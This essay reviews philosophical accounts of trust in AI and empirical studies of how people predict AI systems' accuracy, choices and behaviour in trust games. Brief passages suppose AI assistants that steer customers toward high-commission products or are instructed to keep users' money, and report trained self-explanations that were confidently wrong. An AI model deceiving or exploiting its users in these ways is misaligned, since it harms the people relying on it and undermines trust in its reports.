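Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that the European Commission's expert group was wrong to write guidelines for "trustworthy AI". He accepts that an AI system can be competent and that people can be vulnerable to what it does, but he thinks it lacks the right kind of motive. Designers might program something that works like a motive, but the system would not consciously feel the satisfaction or suffering that comes with caring about someone. He also thinks it can't bear moral responsibility, which stays with the people who develop and use it.

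Ryan was writing about *narrow AI*, meaning systems built for limited tasks. An assistant that can write software, draft letters and manage savings hardly fits that description. But his argument depends on whether the system feels anything and can be held responsible for its actions, and having a wider range of skills doesn't imply either.

One of his supporting arguments is weaker. He says a purely predictive account of trust would rule out a peace treaty with a long-standing enemy, because the enemy's record is so bad. This follows only if people must predict from past behaviour alone. Someone who considered incentives might expect an exhausted enemy to keep the peace because another year of war would ruin it.

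In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree with Ryan that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, but argue that it doesn't need to be. They understand moral trust as expecting someone to do the right thing for the right reasons. A reliable but immoral cousin may be the wrong person to depend on, since he may be just as reliable in doing wrong. Because AI systems cannot recognise moral reasons, Dorsch and Deroy would have developers tell users only how reliable a system is. Their main example is a tool that scores telephone reports of child mistreatment to help staff decide which ones to investigate. Figures on the tool's accuracy would help staff decide how much weight to give a score, while simulated concern for children would not.

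### Replies to Ryan

Simion and Kelp think accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill or good character are too closely tied to human psychology. A self-driving car can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, even though hardly anyone thinks it wishes them well.

Hawley's account looks easier to apply to machines, because a designer's plan could supply the commitments. Simion and Kelp object that a badly designed machine could then count as trustworthy. If the designers of a cancer-detection system left out the most common tumours, it could miss every one of them and still do everything its design required. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by making few commitments, but nobody would want a self-driving car that avoided breaking commitments by refusing every trip.

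They propose that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its function. A heart ought to pump blood, in the sense that a heart that doesn't is malfunctioning. In the same sense, a diagnostic system ought to recognise tumours. The stronger its disposition to do so, the more trustworthy it is, and the context determines how strong that disposition needs to be.

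The proposal has trouble with systems whose function is bad for their users. Simion and Kelp hold that a thing can acquire a function through past successes that help explain why things of its kind still exist. Suppose companies keep making financial assistants because the assistants steer customers toward products that pay a high commission. Steering customers would then seem to be the assistants' function, and an assistant that did it perfectly would count as trustworthy. To avoid this result, the proposal needs to specify whose benefit counts as success.

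Viehoff instead asks which concept of trust would be most useful to have. One of the broader concepts he considers comes from C. Thi Nguyen, who thinks that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning its reliability. People can trust ropes and the ground in this sense, and Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

Viehoff also doubts that betrayal separates people from things as clearly as Baier's followers suppose. If a student he trusted to attend an online meeting doesn't appear, he is slightly annoyed, but "betrayed" would be far too strong a word. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff argues that both cases share the sudden reversal of an expectation. These examples weaken Baier's test but don't refute it, since the violinist would be mistaken to blame the bow.

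Viehoff finds neither the narrow nor the broad concept clearly better, as long as people know which one they are using. But he notes that if AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust, it is also the wrong kind of thing to distrust, and people can only decline to rely on it. Patients and employees often can't decline, because a hospital or company has chosen the system for them. Viehoff thinks they benefit from being able to say that they distrust it, partly because this may push designers to meet a higher standard. Ryan could reply that they should distrust the hospital or the developer, since pressure there would usually be more useful.

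In a reply published in December 2025, Ferrario gives up the search for an extra ingredient. He treats trust as a property that reliance can have more or less of, much as a journey has a speed. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob accepts the system's correct readings and overrules the wrong ones. But he takes much longer, because he studies the documentation, asks other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him an interface for inspecting the system. His colleagues trust the system more because they get the same results with less monitoring. Trust also depends on confidence, so even if hospital policy requires Bob to keep making checks, his trust can still rise as he becomes surer of the system.

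This gives researchers something to measure, though Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically. It works less well as an answer to Ryan, because by Ferrario's measure, women who felt sure of their sexist employer and never checked on him would trust him a great deal. Ryan used the example to reject that conclusion.

### A system that nobody can explain

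It may not matter whether anyone understands how an AI system works if a good forecast is enough for the kind of trust that suits AI. Baron (2025) defends this position in *Trust, Explainability and AI*. He accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require an explanation, but argues that these are the wrong kinds for AI. In an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he gave the example of trusting someone to look after a cat out of goodwill, which requires the cat's owner to understand something of why that person acts. Baron doubts that current AI systems have minds capable of goodwill, so he thinks it would be a mistake to trust them in this way.

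Baron considers two weaker kinds of trust more suitable for AI: Nguyen's unquestioning reliance, and Philip Nickel's proposal for medical AI, in which people give a system discretion over something valuable and expect it to perform as it should. He thinks a good record can be enough for either kind. Doctors in several countries can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy by comparing its answers with what patients turn out to have, without looking inside the system. Baron also imagines someone who finds an alien device that suggests recipes. If its suggestions keep suiting her tastes, she can reasonably rely on it, even if no one could ever explain how it works.

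Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that the opacity of such systems makes them inappropriate to trust. Robertson then argued in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Robertson takes Baron to claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, and this claim depends largely on what makes the basis sound.

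Suppose the alien device has given Alice 300 good recipes, and she invites a guest who is allergic to nuts. If many of the 300 were for people with allergies, that record is good evidence. If none were, she can't tell whether the device takes allergies into account. Baron could say that her evidence is not yet sound for this purpose and that she should test the device on allergies first. An opponent could answer that she noticed this gap only because nut allergies are a familiar danger, and that without an explanation she won't know what other gaps to look for. Baron's position is hard to fault when new cases resemble those already tested, but it becomes weaker as the cases become less familiar.

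Philosophers of science have had a similar argument. Inkeri Koskinen holds that scientists must be able to trust one another, and that this requires someone who can explain, on request, why an AI system classified a particular item as it did. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that scientists need this trust, but thinks Koskinen overlooks how opaque human beings are too. Scientists accept a colleague's expert judgement without tracing how her brain arrived at it, but they usually know a good deal about what people find easy and difficult, which helps them guess when her judgement might fail. They know much less about which tasks are easy or difficult for a new kind of machine.

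### Knowing why a system acts

The philosopher David Danks distinguishes trust based on a system's observed behaviour from trust based on knowing why it behaves that way. The second kind can support predictions about situations that the person trusting the system has never seen.

Suppose an assistant has moved $500 from Alice's current account to her savings on the third of every month for 24 months without overdrawing the account. The formula that counts successes puts her trust at 25/26, or 0.96. But two rules would have produced this record. The assistant may check that the account holds enough money before each transfer, or it may act on the third without checking because her salary usually arrives on the second. When her employer pays her on the tenth next month, an assistant that checks the balance will wait, and one that follows the calendar will overdraw the account.

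Alice can't tell from the 24 months which will happen. If she knows the rule, she can predict the result even though her salary has never been late before. She can also rely safely on the worse assistant, because she knows to switch it off when her payday changes. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) similarly argue that explanations affect whether people are justified in thinking a system trustworthy, and so how much they need to monitor it.

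An explanation helps only if it is true. Bobble might falsely say that the assistant checks the balance, and Alice would never find out as long as her salary arrived on time. But she could keep the balance low one month and see whether the assistant waits. She would learn something about why it acts as it does, without having to look inside it, so the two kinds of trust are less separate in practice than they seem.

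The same reasoning applies to the sexist employer. Women who know that he fears the law can predict what he will do if Parliament repeals it, while his spotless record would mislead them. Knowing someone's motive often improves a forecast. Dorsch and Deroy include this in their definition of reliability, which covers success in relevant situations that have not occurred. Anyone who thinks trust is only prediction can accept all of this and value explanations as highly as Ryan values motives.

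### What the richer concept would change

Suppose Alice agrees with Ryan and her brother Tom agrees with Gambetta, but they agree about every fact concerning Bobble and its assistant. If both put the probability of honest dealing at 0.85 and face the same gains and losses, both should hand over the money. Tom will say he trusts the assistant and Alice will say she relies on it, so to that extent they disagree only about a word.

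Alice and Tom might choose differently if a human adviser were also available. Suppose that being betrayed would hurt Alice as much as losing another $25,000. A dishonest adviser would then be as bad for her as losing $125,000 instead of $100,000, and the chance of success she needs before using him would rise from 0.8 to 125/150, or about 0.83. If she thought the adviser and the assistant each had a 0.82 chance of success, she should use the assistant and turn down the adviser. But this is because of how much betrayal would hurt her, and Tom would choose the same way if it hurt him as much.

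Their views could also affect how much they check the assistant. People may take offence and try less hard when someone checks on them, but Viehoff describes an argument by Pepijn Al that trusting an artefact cannot motivate it. Tact therefore gives Alice no reason to leave the assistant unchecked. Tom can reach the same conclusion, as long as the word "trust" doesn't lead him to treat the assistant like a friend.

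Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy AI will deceive people about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it. Viehoff is less concerned. He cites research in which people who thought AI agents could be trustworthy were no more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. This is some evidence that the word "trustworthy" doesn't confuse people about blame, but it doesn't show whether the word makes them check AI systems less.

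The two sides differ less about blame than about how to define trust. Ryan holds developers and users responsible. Baron compares a failed AI system to a broken-down car, whose manufacturer, if anyone, has betrayed the driver. Nickel's account allows Alice to trust the assistant itself, but he too blames its designers. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, similarly argues for making the social and technical arrangements around AI worthy of trust, rather than just the AI itself. Tom's definition of trust doesn't specify who is to blame, but he can hold it and still sue Bobble.

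If Bobble stole the money, Alice and Tom could both say that the company had betrayed them. If Bobble took every reasonable precaution and the assistant failed anyway, they would have lost their savings, but no one would have betrayed them. Bobble might still owe them compensation, depending on the contract and the law, but Alice's claim would be no stronger than Tom's.

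## How well people predict what an AI will do

So far, Alice has mostly predicted how the assistant will do a job from its record on the same kind of job, such as using two hundred small transfers to help predict the next one. But an assistant that can manage savings can probably also draft letters and explain tax rules, and she can't test it on everything first. She has to guess how well it will do other jobs from the ones she has seen. If people guess badly, they will rely on AI systems for the wrong jobs, however they define trust.

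### From one answer to another

When people see a model answer one question correctly or incorrectly, they revise their expectations of how it will answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these revisions the *human generalization function* in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. For example, a person who sees that a model can do college physics may expect it to manage elementary mathematics too, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

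To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people online. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and made the estimate again. Any change in the estimate came from seeing that answer. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law and literature to reasoning puzzles. The survey did not name any model.

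In a pilot that paired questions at random, people treated most questions as irrelevant to one another and left most of their estimates unchanged. To avoid spending the budget on such pairs, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those as the survey went on. Changes of mind are therefore much more common in the final 18,972 examples than they would be among random pairs.

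People's changes to their estimates followed a pattern. Given the two questions and whether the model had answered the first correctly, BERT scored 0.81 at distinguishing changed estimates from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether the answer was right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For instance, people would doubt the model's ability in chemistry if it failed a simple question about colour, but would change their estimate little if it answered correctly.

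If a pupil solved one problem, people would usually be right to expect the pupil to solve a similar one. This reasoning worked less well with Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023. In one case, the model correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions. That made participants more confident that it would solve an almost identical problem, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user tries both and correctly concludes that the first is only good for arithmetic. She wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics. With ten questions in each subject, she gets these results:

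| Subject | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 asked, 10 right | 10 asked, 10 right |
| Single-variable calculus | Not asked | 10 asked, 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | Not asked | 10 asked, 10 right |
| Total | 10 out of 10 | 20 out of 30 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L* points, Alice scores 10 with the weaker model and 20 − 10*L* with the stronger one. She does better with the stronger model only if *L* is below 1. In her original choice *L* was 4, so the stronger model would leave her with −20. If she had known where it fails, she would have asked it only the 20 questions it answers correctly.

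To see whether real models cause this problem, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well their answers matched people's expectations, which they estimated with BERT. When the user required only 50% confidence before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. When the user required 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that short interactions leave people overconfident about the largest models.

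The example is more convincing than this result. A gap of 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, could be chance. At the 99% setting, the scoring also gives a model little credit for making fewer mistakes, because the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were in its wrong answers. If people were 60% confident in every answer, a model that was wrong one time in ten would score 0.42 and one that was wrong six times in ten would score 0.40. For a user who needed to avoid mistakes, the difference between them would be much bigger. The scores suggest that people were about as overconfident in GPT-4's wrong answers as in those of weaker models, but not that they would have been safer with Alpaca.

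Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with newer models. Vafa and colleagues expected the function to change as people learn more about AI, and recommended collecting such judgements over time.

### Projecting human difficulty

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people generalize about one another's abilities by ranking tasks from easy to hard and individuals from less to more able. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Examiners use much the same model to mark standardized tests. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people also apply it to AI, and assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for a machine.

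One study tested whether ChatGPT struggles with the same problems people do, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average, and did much worse on some problems than on others. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 got 82% right, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Knowing how hard people found a problem therefore didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

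Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder. The 911 people who predicted its answers expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Another 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85% to 30%. Difficulty affected expectations of ChatGPT about half as much as expectations of a human. People may have partly allowed for the machine being different, but some of the gap probably reflects a belief that machines are good at mathematics, because the estimates of the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a human fell about as gently as the estimates for ChatGPT.

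As Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted, participants raised their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that was hard for people, and lowered them more after seeing it fail at one that was easy. The effects were modest. For every ten percentage points of extra difficulty, the rise after a success was 1.6 points larger and the drop after a failure was 0.8 points smaller.

A field experiment tested whether people also project onto AI human ideas of what counts as a reasonable mistake. It used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one it was asked. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install the seat, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make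 the first mistake.

Dreyfuss and Raux took pairs of real errors that parents had rated as equally useless, one more reasonable than the other, and showed each participant only one kind. Unreasonable errors lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who saw unreasonable errors and 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Few went on to use it, about 6 of the 454 people in the first group and 15 of the 451 in the second. Since parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, participants were probably wrong to see a strange mistake as a sign of a bad system. The result may help explain algorithm aversion, since a machine's errors often look stranger than a person's.

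### Why feedback may not correct the mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people a chance to find out for themselves where an AI system fails. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether the one they had picked got it right. The problems were either blue or green. Humans solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should handle ten more problems of each colour.

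The best choice was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI. On average, this would solve 14.4 of the 20 problems, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and had it type out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When they presented the same AI as a nameless "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% made the best choice.

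They explain the persistent mistake by people's assumption that a single general ability determines performance on both kinds of problem. A person who sees the AI do far better than humans on the green problems concludes that it is more able overall, and so must be better at the blue ones too. She then attributes its failures on blue problems to bad luck. She can't easily learn otherwise from feedback, because if she gives every blue problem to the AI, she never sees how well humans would have done.

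In their theoretical model, a person who reasons this way never settles on using the AI for only one kind of problem. Most participants did settle on one kind, so they can't all have been following the model strictly. The penalty for a wrong choice was also small, at 1.2 problems in 20, so participants had little reason to think hard. Still, changing only the presentation raised the share of best choices by 18 percentage points, one of the larger improvements reported.

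### Reading a model's confidence

Users also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the confidence people infer from a model's wording with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each option when answering a multiple-choice question. These probabilities are often a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users don't normally see them.

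Steyvers and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave its chosen answer, then had the model explain that answer. People read the explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. A model might give its answer a probability of 46% but explain it so fluently that a reader puts the chance at 95%. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy and how well people's estimates do. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's probabilities and people's estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. Lee and See would have called this ability to separate them resolution.

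Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 participants using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so participants who expected a more ordinary mix would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, though.

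In a second experiment, the explanations opened with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Matching these words to the model's internal probability narrowed both gaps. This requires no effort from the user, but the wording is only as accurate as the probabilities. If the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the wording will make the user confident in that answer.

### Predicting what an AI will choose

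Alice needs to predict both whether the assistant will be correct and what it would choose when there is no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with her savings. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) studied predictions of the second kind. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine economic choices, such as how many tokens to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

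For every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues call this *anthropomorphic projection*. Participants' predictions also leaned toward their own choices, so someone who gave generously expected the AI to be generous. This *self-projection* must be a mistake, because everyone was predicting the same number.

The two errors fit into one formula. Let *a* be a person's own choice, *m* the average human choice, and *b* the difference between the AI's choice and that average. She expects the AI to choose

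*ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*m* + *rb*,

where *ρ* is how far she projects herself onto it, and *r* is how much of its difference from people she notices. An accurate forecaster has *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose Alice would bet 10 tokens, the average person 40 and the AI 70. If *ρ* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, she expects it to bet 5 + 20 + 6 = 31. She might let it bet for her, and be shocked to find that it had risked more than twice as much as she expected.

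Improving an AI can leave people worse off if they underestimate its errors. In He and colleagues' model, the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from the best one. Suppose Alice can decide for herself without investigating, at an average loss of 1, and that investigating would take too much effort to be worthwhile. The AI's choices are off by 2.1, but she notices only half of this error, so she expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, and decides for herself. The developer then improves the AI so that its choices are off by only 1.9. She now expects a loss of 0.95², or 0.90, and lets the AI decide. Her loss rises from an average of 1 to 1.9², or 3.61.

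People who had used AI more did not predict it more accurately, and He and colleagues found no evidence that they projected themselves onto it much less. In September 2025, another 300 people predicted the choices of other humans. They projected themselves to a similar degree but predicted much more accurately, presumably because other people are more like them than AI is.

This extends the idea of projection to a newer model and a different kind of forecast, without repeating the school mathematics experiments. GPT-4o is now an old model, and later ones may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection will last longer, because it comes from differences between users and doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

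### Conversations and agents

A chatbot's manner can also change over a conversation, and people seem to find this hard to follow. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants read the instructions they had given a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their empathy predictions correlated fairly well with measured empathy (0.68, where 1 is perfect), but they systematically guessed too high or too low on various traits.

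*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) followed this up with 246 people. Each participant read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how it would score on six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated it on the same traits. Karny and colleagues took the true scores from the internal activity of the model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had found the pattern of activity that distinguishes, for example, its empathetic replies from its unempathetic ones, and they measured how strongly that pattern was present at each turn.

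Talking with a chatbot for ten minutes did not make people's predictions about it more accurate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error for an ordinary assistant was 0.57 before the chat. Afterwards, it was 0.64 when measured against the chatbot's average score over the conversation. For a chatbot instructed to play any character the user proposed, the errors were 0.63 and 0.69.

In a second session, some participants saw a chart of the internal scores. After the chat, their ratings were 0.36 standard deviations more accurate than those of people without a chart, a fairly small effect. A chart that changed with every message did better than a fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations. People who never saw a chart became more confident during the study, without good reason, that they could predict the model.

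These improvements are hard to interpret because the chart showed the same scores that Karny and colleagues used to grade participants' ratings. The advantage was largest, at 0.49, for predictions made before the chat, when participants could read the answers off the chart. Rating the whole conversation afterwards took more judgement. One participant ignored the chart, read the replies, and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". Its internal empathy score had been negative throughout, so her rating counted as badly wrong. If the replies were kind, her description was correct, and the chart would have helped her only if the internal score predicted unkind replies later.

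There is less evidence about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user over many steps. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a study of first-time users, who mostly completed the simple tasks the researchers had chosen but misunderstood when and why they needed to take over from the agent. Some thought they had to break a task into steps and assign each one separately. Many felt everything depended on getting the first instruction right. With only 9 to 13 people in each group, the study can't show how common these misunderstandings are. The researchers also didn't ask people to predict what the agent would do next, which is what someone supervising an agent most needs to know.

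### Asking the model to explain itself

A user could ask an AI system why it did something and use the answer to predict what it will do next time. Researchers test how well this works by measuring *simulatability*, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Many studies replace the human with a second model. This predictor sees a question and the first model's answer, then guesses how the first model would respond to a slightly different question. The *simulatability gain* is how much more accurate the predictor is when it also sees the first model's explanation. For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is six percentage points.

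Recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict those answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, helped predictor models ranging in strength from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The ordinary explanations did not help. When the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. These explanations described confidently and in detail what would have changed the model's answer, but they were often wrong.

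The disagreement may come from the kind of behaviour studied, since *Would this change your answer?* looked at mistakes and unusual responses, which a model may be worst at explaining. Its results don't directly measure how well people would predict a model's behaviour. But Alice would find a specific, confident explanation persuasive, and if she already predicted the assistant well, it might make her predictions worse.

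### Treating the model as having beliefs

People often predict one another without any explanation, by asking what a sensible person with the same beliefs and desires would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance* and argued that it can work for machines too. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen than by studying its circuits. Some philosophers go further and hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if this way of predicting it works well enough.

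In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well prediction works for language models. They asked each model about the same case in 16 different ways. For a patient, for example, they asked how likely he was to have chronic kidney disease, whether he should be tested for it, and whether the model would accept various bets on the result. They did this for 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, a party game called Werewolf in which players have hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments.

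If a model acts on beliefs, its answers about a case should all fit a single probability. Suppose it believes that a patient has a 25% chance of being ill. If missing an illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary test, a test is worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 20%, so the model should recommend one. If missing an illness is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%, so it should not. Smolin and Wilder built a statistical observer that inferred this probability from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

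For the most capable models, including versions of GPT-5.6, the observer put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did much worse with weaker models, which often changed their answers when the question was worded differently. For example, they acted only at a higher probability if the choice was presented as a bet. With the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate even for areas and kinds of question the observer had not seen before.

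For the best models, an observer who asked the model for a single probability got over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. For decisions like these, then, an observer can learn a good deal about what a strong model will do by asking it how likely something is.

Stronger models can be easier to predict here, even though Vafa and colleagues worried that people misjudge them more, because the two studies concern different predictions. Vafa and colleagues asked people whether the model would be right. Smolin and Wilder's observer predicts what the model will do, and a model can act consistently on a false belief. The observer would correctly predict, for example, that such a model will recommend a test for a healthy patient. The observer had also learned from about 320 cases in each area, an advantage most users lack. A person who takes the intentional stance has to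 decide for herself what the model believes, and may well assume that it shares her own beliefs, as He and colleagues' participants did with their preferences.

The beliefs can also change within a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two less capable models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in their answers came from which line of reasoning they happened to follow. An observer could predict a decision better when the probability and the decision followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. If Alice wants to know what the assistant will do with a difficult transfer, she should ask for its estimate in the conversation where it is making the decision.

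She would still have to assume that the estimate is sincere. Smolin and Wilder didn't test a model that had a reason to hide what it believed. In their Werewolf games, the models always took the role of an ordinary player trying to find the werewolf, never the werewolf, who has to lie to survive.

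## What repeated dealings with an AI partner teach people

People who work with a colleague for years learn how she treats them as well as what she can do. Economists use the trust game and similar games to test whether people learn the same things about an AI partner. Skill hardly matters in these games. The partner can either repay or keep the money it is given, so its choices reveal its disposition.

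### First encounters

People often expect less of an AI partner than of a person before they have any experience of working with AI. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five short games online, with ChatGPT making some of the partners' decisions. In their version of the trust game, a player could send a partner 2 units of money or nothing. Players sent the money 74% of the time when a person would decide how much to return, and 62% when ChatGPT would. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT than with a person in a Prisoner's Dilemma (49% against 56%), and afterwards rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people.

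These low expectations were only partly right. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so players had less to fear from it than from a person. But in the trust game it often sent money and returned little, so players had good reason to be cautious. They could not learn how ChatGPT behaved in each game, because the experiment gave them no feedback between games. Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly change how they treated it. People who found AI decisions hard to predict held back more, as we would expect if trust depends on prediction.

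Low expectations explain why someone might refuse to trust an AI, but not why she would exploit one that had already cooperated. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied both decisions in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, comparing 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In their trust game, the first player could stop, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each person played once, with either a human or an AI.

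| Country | Trusted a human | Trusted an AI | Repaid a human | Repaid an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 74% | 78% | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 68% | 79% | 66% | 56% |

Americans trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person, but they repaid it less than half as often. They had not expected it to be selfish, since 83% of the American second players had predicted that it would trust them. Karpus and colleagues call this *algorithm exploitation*. In Japan, the difference between repaying a human and repaying an AI could have been due to chance. Participants there also felt guiltier about exploiting an AI, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

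The second player already knows that her partner has trusted her, so she does not need to predict what her partner will do. The low American figure therefore measures how trustworthy people are toward machines, and people can be untrustworthy toward machines even when they trust them highly.

### Choosing between people and bots

People can correct a mistaken first impression if they see how their partners behave and know which of them are AI. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 people to test how much it matters to know which partners are AI, and reported them in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. Their conference paper, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, describes two such experiments in detail, with 675 participants.

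In each round, a *selector* receives 10 points and can keep them or give them to one of two candidates. Before choosing, she can send each candidate a question and read the reply. If she gives the points away, they triple, and the chosen candidate returns as many of the 30 as it had decided to. After choosing, she sees what both candidates decided. The combination of players changes each round.

In the mixed groups, five people and five bots played the candidates. GPT-4o controlled the bots and was given the rules but no suggested strategy. The bots returned 19 points on average and the human candidates about 11. The bots' messages were also easy to recognise by their length, averaging 120 characters compared with 48 for people. A selector who noticed this could have nearly doubled her points by choosing the candidate with the longer reply. Yet selectors who gave their points away chose a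 human 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

Nobody in this experiment knew that there were bots, and selectors showed no bias against them. Their choices followed what they expected each candidate to return. They expected about 14 points from a bot, 5 fewer than bots returned. Their expectations of human candidates were accurate at first, but by the last round they expected about 14 points from people who returned fewer than 10.

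Jiang and colleagues call this *misattribution*, because selectors credited people with the bots' generosity. Suppose Alice has seen five bots return 19 points each and five people return 11 each. If she thinks they are all the same kind of player, she will reasonably expect the next one to return 15. Her estimate is right on average, but it is too low for every bot and too high for every person, and it gives her no reason to prefer either. The bots raise her opinion of all candidates, so people benefit from the bots' generosity as much as the bots do. In groups without bots, selectors predicted returns accurately and made fewer poor choices (32% of rounds, compared with 43% in the mixed groups).

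In the second experiment, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, and half of the groups also saw an icon showing which ones were. At first the icons made selectors favor humans, whom they chose 59% of the time in the first two rounds. In the last five of the ten rounds, they chose humans only 42% of the time. By the end they expected 18 points from a bot and 13 from a person. They still expected too much from people, but they lost fewer points through poor choices than selectors without icons, who kept choosing humans about half the time.

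Each of these shifts is only just statistically significant, with 15 groups in each condition. The 42% human share also overstates how often selectors preferred humans. If the pairs were random, about two in nine contained only humans, so a selector who always preferred bots would still have chosen a human about 22% of the time.

The selectors learned how bots behave in general. They could not track individual candidates across rounds, because the game labelled them only A and B. Their conclusions were sound within the experiment, where one model played all the bots with much the same instructions. It would be dangerous to apply them to Bobble's assistant, which might run on the same model but have instructions to keep the money.

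### Learning from a failure to repay

Alice deals with one assistant for a long time, which is closer to the experiment in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025). Its 148 participants played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, some labelled human and others AI. A program controlled all the partners and gave each a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of repaying, which participants had to discover.

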